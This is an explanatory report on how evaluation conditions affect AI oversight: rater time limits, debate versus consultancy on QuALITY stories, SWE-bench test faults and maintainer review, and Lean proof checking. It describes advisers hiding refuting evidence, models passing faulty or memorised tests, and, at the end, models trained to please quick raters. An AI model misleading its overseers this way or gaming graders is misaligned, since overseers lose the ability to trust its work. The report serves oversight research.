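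Another problem is that people spend longer on hard items and also get more of them wrong, which can hide a real benefit of time or even make it look harmful. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked the mouse movements of people choosing between two AI responses. Raters tended to agree less when reading times were long and more when they reread a response. The long reading times may reflect pairs that were hard to choose between. Rereading could be a sign of careful checking, but raters mostly went back to the response they ended up choosing, so they may have been looking for support for a choice they had already made.

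If so, extra time could make a mistaken rater more confident in the mistake. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on methods for overseeing AI systems, calls for experiments on whether more time helps or harms judges who start out with the wrong answer. None of the experiments above separates those judges from the rest.

### Which errors does another minute catch?

A simple model of searching helps to explain why some of these studies found large effects and others almost none. Suppose that a judge has the same chance of spotting an error in every second of looking, and that spotting it takes an average time T. The chance of having spotted it by time t is then:

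P(spotted by t) = 1 − e^(−t/T)

| Average time to spot the error | After 1 minute | After 2 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 seconds | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 90 seconds | 49% | 74% | 100% |
| 20 minutes | 5% | 10% | 63% |

A second minute adds 25 points for an error that takes a minute and a half to find, but only about five for one buried in a long document and almost nothing for one that people notice in ten seconds. A study that compares one minute with two could therefore find a large effect or hardly any, depending on which errors its raters were looking for. How long a developer should give raters also depends on the error. A short limit is enough for an obvious one. For a wrong detail in a 5,000-word story, a second minute is mostly wasted, and the useful choice is between a quick look and a proper reading.

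The model underestimates how much long reviews miss. If we fit it to the CAMELYON16 panel, a large metastasis takes about 21 seconds to spot on average and a small one about two minutes. A pathologist with 14 minutes per slide should then miss fewer than one in a thousand of the slides with small metastases. The slow pathologist missed about three of the 49 cancerous slides and more than a quarter of the individual metastases. Some tumours must be much harder to see than the average small one, and some may be impossible to recognise without the stain.

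Lack of knowledge can also limit how much extra time helps. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. On one table, where the AI's figure was right, accuracy was 21%, because workers needed to know about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Someone who doesn't know the difference is unlikely to learn it by looking at the table for longer.

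Time limits are still normal in expert evaluation. *JudgmentBench* (2026) asks legal experts to try to spend no more than 20 minutes judging a piece of AI-written legal work, even if they feel they need longer. Some tasks come with documents of over 100 pages, which the experts may skim or search. At 400 words a page and 250 words a minute, 100 pages would take 160 minutes to read. Twenty minutes may be plenty for judging whether an email to a client is clear and well organised, but it is probably not enough to notice that the email leaves out an exception on page 83 of the documents, unless the expert already knows to search for it.

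Evaluators for *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI systems on real freelance projects, had 20 minutes to compare an AI system's work with a professional's, or 30 minutes to compare two AI systems' work. The researchers chose these limits after preliminary tests and considered them ample for most projects. They expect evaluations to take longer as AI work improves, which makes sense because the obvious failures will disappear first and the remaining ones will take longer to find. But if evaluators stop when they feel finished, as the debate judges did, they could finish sooner than before because the work looks fine, so their response times may not show that they need more time.

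## How much does access to the source change verdicts?

In two studies of debate, judges answered questions about a story they never saw. All they knew of it came from people or AI systems that had read it and were arguing to win.

### Judging a story without reading it

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave pairs of debaters a science fiction story from QuALITY and a question about it. One debater argued for the right answer, and the other for the wrong answer that careful readers had most often picked as the most tempting. The researchers took the questions from QuALITY-HARD and kept only those that every untimed reader had answered correctly.

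In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. The software highlighted these quotations so the judge knew they came word for word from the story. A debater could misdescribe the plot or leave things out, but couldn't invent a highlighted line. The judge could question both debaters and decided after each round whether to continue.

At the end, the judge gave a probability for each answer, which Michael and colleagues scored like this:

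score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability that the judge gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. Before any penalty for extra rounds, a judge who gives the right answer 90% scores −0.15, and one who gives it 5% scores −4.3, so the score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their score, which affected only their place on a leaderboard.

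Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser who has read the story argues for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong half of the time, and the judge has to work out whether it is. The adviser gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so a round of consultancy can contain as much text as one of debate. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, because the judge depends on an expert who may be arguing for something false.

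### Consultancy judges saw more text and did worse

Debate judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 sessions, and consultancy judges in 74% of 96. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would occur about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). This is fairly weak evidence that debate works better, especially since the debates began in February 2023 and Michael and colleagues added consultancy in June, after some of the participants had changed. When they adjusted for differences between judges, the p-value stayed just under 0.05.

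The average debate revealed 3.5% of the story, or roughly 170 words, while the average consultancy revealed 5.8%. The amount of text a judge sees is therefore a poor measure of access. Who chooses the text seems to matter more, because an adviser defending a wrong answer will leave out the passage that refutes it, while an opposing debater will quote it. Advisers who argued for the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time.

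The story "The Cool War" shows how this happens. Pashkov, a Soviet spy, sells small arms to two Cubans, and the judge has to decide whether Pashkov wants them to make trouble for the Americans or to serve as scapegoats. According to the answer key, he wants scapegoats. In the consultancy, the adviser argued for the other answer and kept returning to a line in which Pashkov tells the Cubans that he favours disturbances near the United States. The judge asked for the beginning and end of the story, a plot summary, and the best evidence for the other side. After 11 speeches from the adviser, the judge still gave the wrong answer a 60% chance of being right.

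The adviser quoted a sentence in which Pashkov pockets an invoice from the Cubans' table, but never quoted the later line in which he leaves the invoice in a stolen car, although another of the adviser's quotations began fewer than 30 words after that line. In the debate about the same question, the opposing debater quoted the line about the car in the third round, and the judge finished 99% confident in the right answer.

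Judges found it hard to tell when an adviser was hiding something. The average consultancy judge scored −1.24, which is worse than answering 50% and stopping immediately. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 of this. Although these judges were right 74% of the time, they were so overconfident when wrong that even without the penalty they would have scored no better than by always answering 50%. Debate judges did better, averaging −0.89.

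*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it wouldn't otherwise endorse. If an adviser were right 90% of the time, a judge who simply believed the adviser would be too. The 74% is a reasonable estimate for a rater whose adviser is as likely to mislead as to help, but it's probably too pessimistic for a rater using an ordinary AI system.

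Debate also saves the judge some reading. A session contained about 1,000 words, which take four minutes to read, while the story takes about 20. But two other people had to read the story and argue about it, so the method saves time overall only if the debaters' time matters little, as it would if they were AI systems.

### Where the 92.5% ceiling comes from

How much the judges lost by not reading the story depends on how well they would have done after reading it. Michael and colleagues estimated this from the debaters' ratings instead of testing it. The debaters had read the story, and after each debate they rated the official answer from 1 (wrong) to 5 (right).

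The debaters gave a 3, meaning that both answers were equally defensible, 10% of the time. They gave a 2 in 1% of cases and a 1 in 2%. Michael and colleagues counted each 3 as a 50% chance that the official answer was right. These rounded figures give 87% + 5% = 92%, close to the 92.5% they report. On this estimate, a judge who knew the whole story would disagree with the answer key on about 7.5% of the questions, and the debate judges' 84% is only 8.5 points below the best achievable score.

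The ceiling could be too low or too high. Debaters who had argued for the wrong answer may have come to believe it, which would make the answer key look worse than it is. But the debaters saw the official answer before they rated it, and some may have deferred to it. Judges were also told to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, even if they thought another answer was better, so a judge who is good at guessing what the writer had in mind can score above the ceiling.

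The doubts are still surprising, because every untimed reader had agreed with the key on all of these questions. But for 59% of the questions there were only three such readers, and they spent three minutes or less on each question. The debaters had searched the same story for evidence about a single question, and this slower review raised doubts about some verdicts that QuALITY's slow review had treated as settled.

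Michael and colleagues also looked for the cause of each mistaken verdict. They tagged 13% of the mistaken debates (about three of roughly 24) as bad questions, meaning that the question assumed something false or the official answer was plainly wrong. Leaving those three out would raise the judges' accuracy from 84% to 86%.

This check can only make the judges look better, because Michael and colleagues examined only the sessions in which the judge disagreed with the key. If a judge agreed with a wrong key, the session counted as a success and nobody rechecked it.

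### Debates between AI systems

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a debater and found no advantage for debate. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, often repeated itself, and argued poorly for wrong answers.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with GPT-4-Turbo. They generated 16 drafts of each speech and had a model pick the most persuasive one. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly. Debates had three rounds and at most 900 words. In the main test, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

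| What the judge had | Michael and colleagues, human advisers | Khan and colleagues, AI advisers |
|---|---:|---:|
| The question and two answers | No data | 60% |
| One adviser, with quotations | 74% | 78% |
| Two debaters, with quotations | 84% | 88% |
| The whole story | No data | No data |

The 60% comes from a separate run on 24 other questions, because people can't judge the same question afresh a second time. Each question is worth about four points, so a few that are unusually easy to guess could noticeably raise the average. Debate's 28-point lead over no help therefore comes from different sets of questions, but it is large enough that this probably doesn't matter much.

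Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. This is odd if the judges mainly lacked information, since questions should have helped them get it. Khan and colleagues found that the most common cause of mistakes in debate, contributing to 67% of them, was that the debater with the right answer chose quotations poorly. It is hard for judges to correct this by asking questions when they don't know that a better passage exists.

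### Why the borrowed 89% is a weak comparison

Khan and colleagues used an 89% figure from QuALITY instead of having people judge the questions with the full text. They expected their own judges to do at least that well if they could read the stories. The 88% for debate is close to this figure, which suggests that judges lose almost no accuracy by not reading the story.

But the 89% is the accuracy of a majority vote among three readers who each chose from four options, while the 88% is the average for single judges choosing between two. When Khan and colleagues pooled several judges' verdicts on each question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy in debate rose to between 95% and 98%. These panels had never seen the story but scored higher than the panel that had read all of it, probably because the two groups answered questions of different difficulty.

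The 89% covers all of QuALITY-HARD, including questions on which the original readers disagreed. Both debate studies dropped those questions. Khan and colleagues also required every untimed reader to find the question unambiguous, then checked each question by hand. The original untimed readers scored 100% on the remaining questions, but only because the researchers selected questions those readers had answered correctly.

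A made-up example shows where new readers might fall between these two figures. Suppose untimed readers get the easier half of the hard questions right 98% of the time and the harder half 80% of the time, for an average of 89%. Three independent readers will all be right on 94% of the easier questions and 51% of the harder ones. If we keep only the questions all three got right, nearly two thirds of them will be easier ones, and a new reader will score about 92%. Having two options instead of four would raise that score further.

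How well debate appears to work depends on how accurate people would be with the full text. Debate raised accuracy by 28 points over no help. If people with the full text would score 89%, debate closes 97% of the gap between no access and full access. If they would score 95%, it closes 80%, and if they would score 100%, it closes 70%. A developer deciding whether quotations can replace the source would want to know which of these scores is right.

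Finding this out would have taken only about 50 hours, in a project that used more than a thousand hours of judging. That estimate assumes three new readers for each of the 47 questions, at a little over 20 minutes per story.

Neither study shows how access to the source changes verdicts on questions where careful readers disagree. Excluding such questions makes sense in an experiment that needs a clear right answer, but users also ask ambiguous questions, and reading the whole source may not settle them.

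### Does debate do more than find the right passage?

Parrish and colleagues' judges could skim the passage for 90 seconds, and debate did not help them. Michael and colleagues suggest that those judges may have learned enough from skimming to pay little attention to the arguments. They also note other differences, including that their own judges could ask questions and prolong the debate, and they warn against comparing the accuracy figures directly. Elasky and colleagues similarly conclude from the debate literature that the advantage of debate weakens when the judge can see the passage, so some of the benefit probably comes from finding evidence for the judge.

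Other results support this. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were most accurate when given quotations without arguments, less accurate when given both, and least accurate when given arguments alone. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. If debaters help mainly by finding the relevant passage, a good search tool might help a quick rater about as much, though neither study tested one.

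Quotations cannot always replace reading the whole text. Khan and colleagues judged that the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the mistaken debates and required large inferences from the text in 14%. A character's feelings may show in a dozen small remarks, none convincing on its own. A slow reviewer who has read the whole story can form an impression that a debater would struggle to convey in three short speeches.

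A critic can help even when the judge has full access to the source, at least when the judge is an AI system. Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, and the judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five model pairings, lowering the false positive rate in those three by 7 to 10 points. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the criticism instead of just summarising it. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement beyond the first critique.

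### Debate about public facts

People already have beliefs about most things they ask an AI system, though not about the plot of an obscure science fiction story. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on facts about science and technology, with no hidden source text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over a pair of statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States held back an existing market for supersonic passenger flights by banning them in the 1970s. The false one was that the government funded research into such flights and concluded that they weren't viable. Each participant chose a statement, read three rounds of debate, and chose again.

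Carro and colleagues report 507 human judgments from five experiments. Their main result, a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from the 92 people in one of those experiments. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy among 80 people went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

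The low starting point probably exaggerates the gain from debate, since people who guess should get 50%. In two of the other experiments, participants also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Combining these with the first group gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Ten points is probably a better estimate of the effect than 16.

Carro and colleagues set the reference answers themselves. They took each true statement from a source they considered reliable, such as NASA's material on black holes, and wrote a false statement of similar length and detail to go with it. No expert in the relevant field checked the statements. This standard is weaker than QuALITY's vote among several readers, although many of the facts are easy to confirm.

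Participants were told not to look anything up. One false statement was that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, never generated any plasma, which a minute's search would refute. People with a browser would almost certainly have done much better than 58.6%. The participants also couldn't check the debaters' assertions, whereas the judges in the QuALITY studies were given verified quotations. This may be part of the reason why accuracy after debate was so much lower in this study, although many participants also had a mistaken belief to overcome.

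### When researchers look up only the disagreements

Reviewers can also look things up to decide between two existing sets of labels. In SAFE, a 2024 study of whether the claims in long AI answers are factual, researchers re-examined claims on which crowd workers' labels disagreed with the results of an automated search. This saves time by limiting slow review to claims where at least one of the two labels must be wrong.

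Reviewing only the disagreements also makes both sides look more accurate than they are. Suppose that crowd workers and an automated search agree on 800 of 1,000 claims, and that researchers review the other 200 and side with the search on 150 of them. The crowd then has 150 known errors and the search has 50, a ratio of three to one. If both were also wrong on 40 of the claims they agreed on, the true totals would be 190 and 90, a ratio of about two to one. The researchers would have to check a sample of the agreed claims to detect these shared errors.

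### Access without expertise

Reading a QuALITY story requires no special training, but with GPQA, people can have plenty of access to sources and still lack the background to use them. GPQA is a 2023 set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not easily give the answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, although they could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes on average. Guessing would give 25%. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting problems that they identified in retrospect.

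The non-experts had far more time than the debate judges and could consult far more text. The web probably contains nearly everything needed to answer a question about organic chemistry, but it can take years to learn how the facts relate. Since GPQA did not test non-experts without the web, it can't show exactly how much the web helped them. If they would have done at least as well as guessing without it, the web raised their accuracy by at most nine percentage points.

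GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that developers usually report, is less useful for comparing experts with non-experts. It contains only questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong, so it exaggerates the gap between the two groups, as QuALITY-HARD exaggerates the gap between slow and quick readers.

These results are from 2023, when GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond questions. Elasky and colleagues note that frontier models now do well on graduate-level science, so raters increasingly have to judge answers from systems that know more about the subject than they do. If a developer gives ordinary raters half an hour and a browser to check such answers, the review will be slow but may still be a poor reference standard. Checking one proposed answer could be easier than choosing among four, but a rater who can't follow the chemistry will have trouble with either.

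Debaters can only supply knowledge they have. When Khan and colleagues tried debates between copies of GPT-4 on GPQA questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to make a persuasive case, and they didn't help the judge. A current model would know much more, but a judge without training in chemistry would still have to decide whether its argument was sound. A verified textbook quotation would help only if the judge could tell that it applied to the question.

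## What does running or mechanically checking the output add?

People can run a program they don't understand and look at the result, but they have to either trust or reject a chemist's argument they can't follow.

### A program that fails on one input

A website wants usernames to contain only letters, digits and a few symbols. This short Python program looks as if it enforces the rule:

```python
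import re

def is_valid(username):
    return re.match(r'^[\w.@+-]+$', username) is not None
```

The pattern in quotation marks stands for the start of the name, then one or more allowed characters, then the end of the name. The program accepts "anna" and rejects "anna smith", because a space isn't an allowed character. But in Python the dollar sign also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so the program accepts "anna" followed by a line break. Two users could then have names that look identical on screen.

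The error comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the pattern and its repair, which replaces the dollar sign with a symbol that matches only at the very end. A rater needs to know an obscure rule of Python to find the error by reading the code, but can find it by running the program with a name ending in a line break. The rater still has to think of trying such a name, and one who tries ten ordinary names instead may become more confident in a faulty program.

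Running more tests doesn't necessarily help. Another real error that OpenAI describes is in a function that should find every x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The function missed x = 0 whenever a was a multiple of p. If a tester picks values of a at random, each one has a 1/p chance of exposing the error, so the chance that k tests all miss it is:

P(all k tests miss) = (1 − 1/p)^k

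The programming problems that Wen and colleagues used had an average of 34 tests each. That many tests would miss the error 13% of the time if p is 17 and 97% of the time if p is 1,009. A tester who thinks to try a multiple of p finds it on the first attempt.

Tests also provide little information about how a program is written. A change can pass all of them and still duplicate 200 lines from elsewhere in the project, and someone will later have to keep both copies consistent.

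### Would the maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a reported problem that a programmer later fixed. The AI system gets the report and the old code and writes its own fix without seeing the tests. An automated grader then runs tests that the old code fails and tests of features that should keep working.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared automated grading with human review twice. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR's own staff reviewed code for 18 tasks from two large projects. They found that working code often wasn't usable as it stood, because it lacked tests or had problems with formatting or general quality. In March 2026, METR published a larger study with four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Two were from scikit-learn, one from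 Sphinx and one from pytest.

The four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 tasks and five models. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the acceptance rates are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The automated grader had passed 265 of the changes and failed 31. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change. It asked them to accept the change or request revisions as they normally would, but to ignore whether it came with new tests.

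For its main result, METR counted a change as accepted only if it passed the grader and a maintainer would merge it into the project. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the grader's. Correcting for inconsistent reviewing reduced the gap to 24.2 points.

### Correcting for the reviewers' own inconsistency

METR based the correction on 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. It mixed these in with the AI-written ones, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would get a corrected score of 50%.

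The two gaps imply that the grader passed about 58% of the models' attempts and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the correction. Of the changes that passed the grader, maintainers accepted about 39%, or 58% after the correction. METR says maintainers would still reject roughly half of the changes that passed.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written code as often as good human-written code, and that they never accept bad code. If they accepted 10% of the bad changes, the share of grader-approved changes that deserved merging would be 51% instead of 58%. The 68% is also uncertain because it is based on 47 changes. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's published margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty.

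Experts rejected a third of the changes that their own projects had merged, which is odd. Standards may have risen since, and the maintainers were reviewing old versions of the code. But they also rated these changes as 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so most of the disagreement seems to have been about minor details. METR therefore repeated the analysis with a looser criterion, counting any change that a maintainer rated above 80%. The gap before correction was still 23.8 points, so disagreement about minor details can't explain all of the gap.

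Individual reviewers may explain part of the gap. The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the study can't show whether pytest has stricter standards or a stricter reviewer.

### Why they rejected working code

Maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: the change didn't fix the problem or had bugs of its own, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two are errors that better tests might have caught. A maintainer who rejects working code because it is clumsy is judging something the grader doesn't test.

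The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that a considerable share of the rejections of code that had passed the tests were for basic functional errors. The reasons for rejection also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to fix the problem. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

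The maintainers reviewed the changes without their usual automated systems, which run a project's tests and check style on every proposed change. METR couldn't keep those systems working on old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the changes had passed an automated grader and asked them to do their best. METR does not say whether any of them ran the code on their own computers. It asked how long each review took but did not publish the times. The human-written changes altered about 17 lines on average, so careful reading need not have taken long.

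This comparison is therefore between running code alone and expert reading alone. Maintainers with working tools might have found more bugs or dropped some suspicions after trying the code.

The choice of judge greatly affects claims about ability. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes based on the grader's results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, though both figures involve some extrapolation. The models had one attempt at each task, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after a review, so the 8-minute figure probably understates what the model could have done with feedback.

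### When the tests are wrong

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the grader. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed changes from 27 tasks. They found only one task on which the grader had rejected a valid change. The sample was not random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of such errors of up to 19%.

OpenAI found many more faulty tests among the tasks that models tended to fail. Its February 2026 audit covered 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

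In 49 tasks the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type labels, and the tests tried to import a function named `get_annotation`, which wasn't in the description, so a correct solution with any other function name failed. In another 26 tasks the tests checked features that the description had left out. One of these was the root-finding function above. The original programmer had fixed three problems at once and tested all three, but the task description included only the missing zero.

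OpenAI also audited SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had recommended. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that an automated filter first flagged suspicious tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task and had to form their own view before seeing the automated analysis.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
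| Tasks the engineers reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Engineers per task | At least 6 | 5 |
| Tasks with serious faults | 82 | 249 |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59% | 87% |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16% | 34% |

The shares of reviewed tasks found faulty are high because OpenAI chose tasks that were likely to have problems. The shares of the whole benchmark are closer to minimum estimates, since no engineer in these audits looked at the remaining tasks. Even so, 16% is well above the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI has some interest in blaming the tests when its models fail, but the examples it published are easy to verify.

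The 82 faulty tasks had already passed a slow review in 2024, when OpenAI had three experts examine each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 to create SWE-bench Verified. The engineers who reviewed them later probably did better partly because they knew which tasks the models kept failing and could investigate why.

Reviewing only failures also misses the opposite fault, tests so weak that wrong solutions pass. METR's maintainers found such tests because they mostly reviewed changes that had passed. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, weak tests were the fault engineers named most often on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI's AI agents named it on only 4.1% of the same tasks, although they could run the tests and inspect the project. Overall, 200 tasks were judged broken in the agents' review and 249 in the engineers' review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation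 of the benchmark.

Models now also pass many of the broken tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and memory could explain others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests needed a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show whether a model worked out a solution or had seen it before.

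### What a proof checker verifies

A mathematical proof covers every input, while tests cover only some. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or AI systems write a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules. Unlike a human reviewer's judgment, this check isn't affected by fatigue or persuasive writing.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company supplied Lean code for many of the proofs and would add more later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated the argument in one and a construction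 that the other two depended on.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three withdrawn ones did not, as Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. A faithful Lean version of the argument would have failed at the wrong sign. But all three withdrawals stem from a single mistake, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so the mistake was more likely than not to fall among those by chance alone. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence about how much safer the checked manuscripts are.

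The Lean code that accompanies a paper may not check its main result. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its code proves a corollary from section 5, not the conjecture itself, though Xena Project considers the corollary impressive. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and apparently published some of it unfinished.

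### Does the formal statement say what the author meant?

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena Project gives a Lean version that looks right but uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, because Lean checks proofs and cannot check whether a statement matches the theorem the author intended.

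This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement and someone would probably notice the error when the proof failed. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone accidentally requires n to be both at least 3 and at most 2. No number meets that condition, so the theorem holds trivially, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor point out in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and that people who rely on one need to learn to read the statement.

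Reading the statement is usually much quicker than checking the proof, and an expert could spot the zero in Fermat's Last Theorem in seconds. But the statement can depend on long definitions. Axiom, a company, produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of a large family of algebraic structures. Its statement relies on definitions that fill about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The Xena Project's blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

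### A correct theorem with a wrong argument

The written proof may be wrong even when the formal statement is right. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a wrong proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the expression is 1. When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof of its own. A rater who took the successful check as approval of the original argument would have accepted a wrong proof.

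Bastounis and colleagues found smaller mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code for OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One written lemma bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. The researchers accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they don't claim that the written lemma is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative version elsewhere can't rely on the Lean code for it.

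### Several checkers and the same statement

Proof checkers have bugs too. In August 2026, Lean's developers dealt with errors in its kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how users can now recheck a proof with four additional kernels. Claude models wrote one of them in Lean, along with a proof that its checking method is consistent. Lean's compiler could still introduce a mistake, so the developers also have a translation of that kernel in the programming language Rust. The two compilers are unlikely to have the same bug, so it would be hard to get a false proof past both kernels.

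Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't help if the statement being proved is badly chosen, because every kernel checks the same statement. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, reviewed the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen claims on the site's pages still went beyond what the files proved.

An ordinary reviewer may also lack the computing power to run the check. Anthropic asked the blogger behind the Xena Project to look at a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

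### Who chose the tests?

The independence of a tool's verdict depends on who wrote the tests or the formal statement. Suppose a shop accepts returns "within 30 days", and an AI system wrongly takes this to exclude day 30. If the same system writes the refund program and its tests, both will contain the mistake and every test will pass. If a shop employee writes the tests from the shop's rules, a test with a return on day 30 will expose the mistake.

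SWE-bench's tests are independent of the AI systems in this sense, because programmers wrote them for an earlier human fix. Some are too narrow because they check for details of that fix, so reviewers need to examine a failed test before counting it as an error. If the failing case is concrete, such as a username with a line break, a person can confirm the error in seconds. A passed test is harder to follow up, because the reviewer has to think of an input that nobody tried.

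Tests can miss bugs, which matters when researchers use test results as gold labels. Suppose a Python program checks usernames with a regular expression ending in `$`, which also matches just before a final line break. If no test username contains a line break, the program can pass, and a quick rater who correctly rejects it will be marked wrong. Researchers could catch such cases by asking raters who reject a passing program for an input on which it fails, then running the program on that input.

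An expert with ten minutes to review a theorem that has a Lean proof would usually do better to check the formal statement than the written argument. The written argument needs its own review if people will learn from it or reuse its lemmas.

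## What happens when a model has been trained to please quick raters?

A quick rater's false positive rate can rise after training even if the model has not learned to persuade anyone. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, and raters who spend three minutes on each catch the 60 with obvious errors and approve the 40 with subtle ones. The developer trains the model on these verdicts, which removes 45 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. Raters now approve 40 of the remaining 55 wrong answers, so the false positive rate rises from 40% to 73%, even though the model gives fewer wrong answers and the raters approve no more of them than before.

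It would be more worrying if a model's wrong answers became more convincing while their number stayed the same. Wen and colleagues tested for this in 2024 with small models of that time.

### What the training rewarded

Wen and colleagues treat correctness, human approval and the automatic score as three rewards. They call correctness the oracle reward and the automatic score the training reward. In their study, an answer was correct if it matched QuALITY's answer key, and a program was correct if it passed all its tests. They write that experts without a time limit typically establish correctness, which makes the oracle reward too expensive to use on a large scale.

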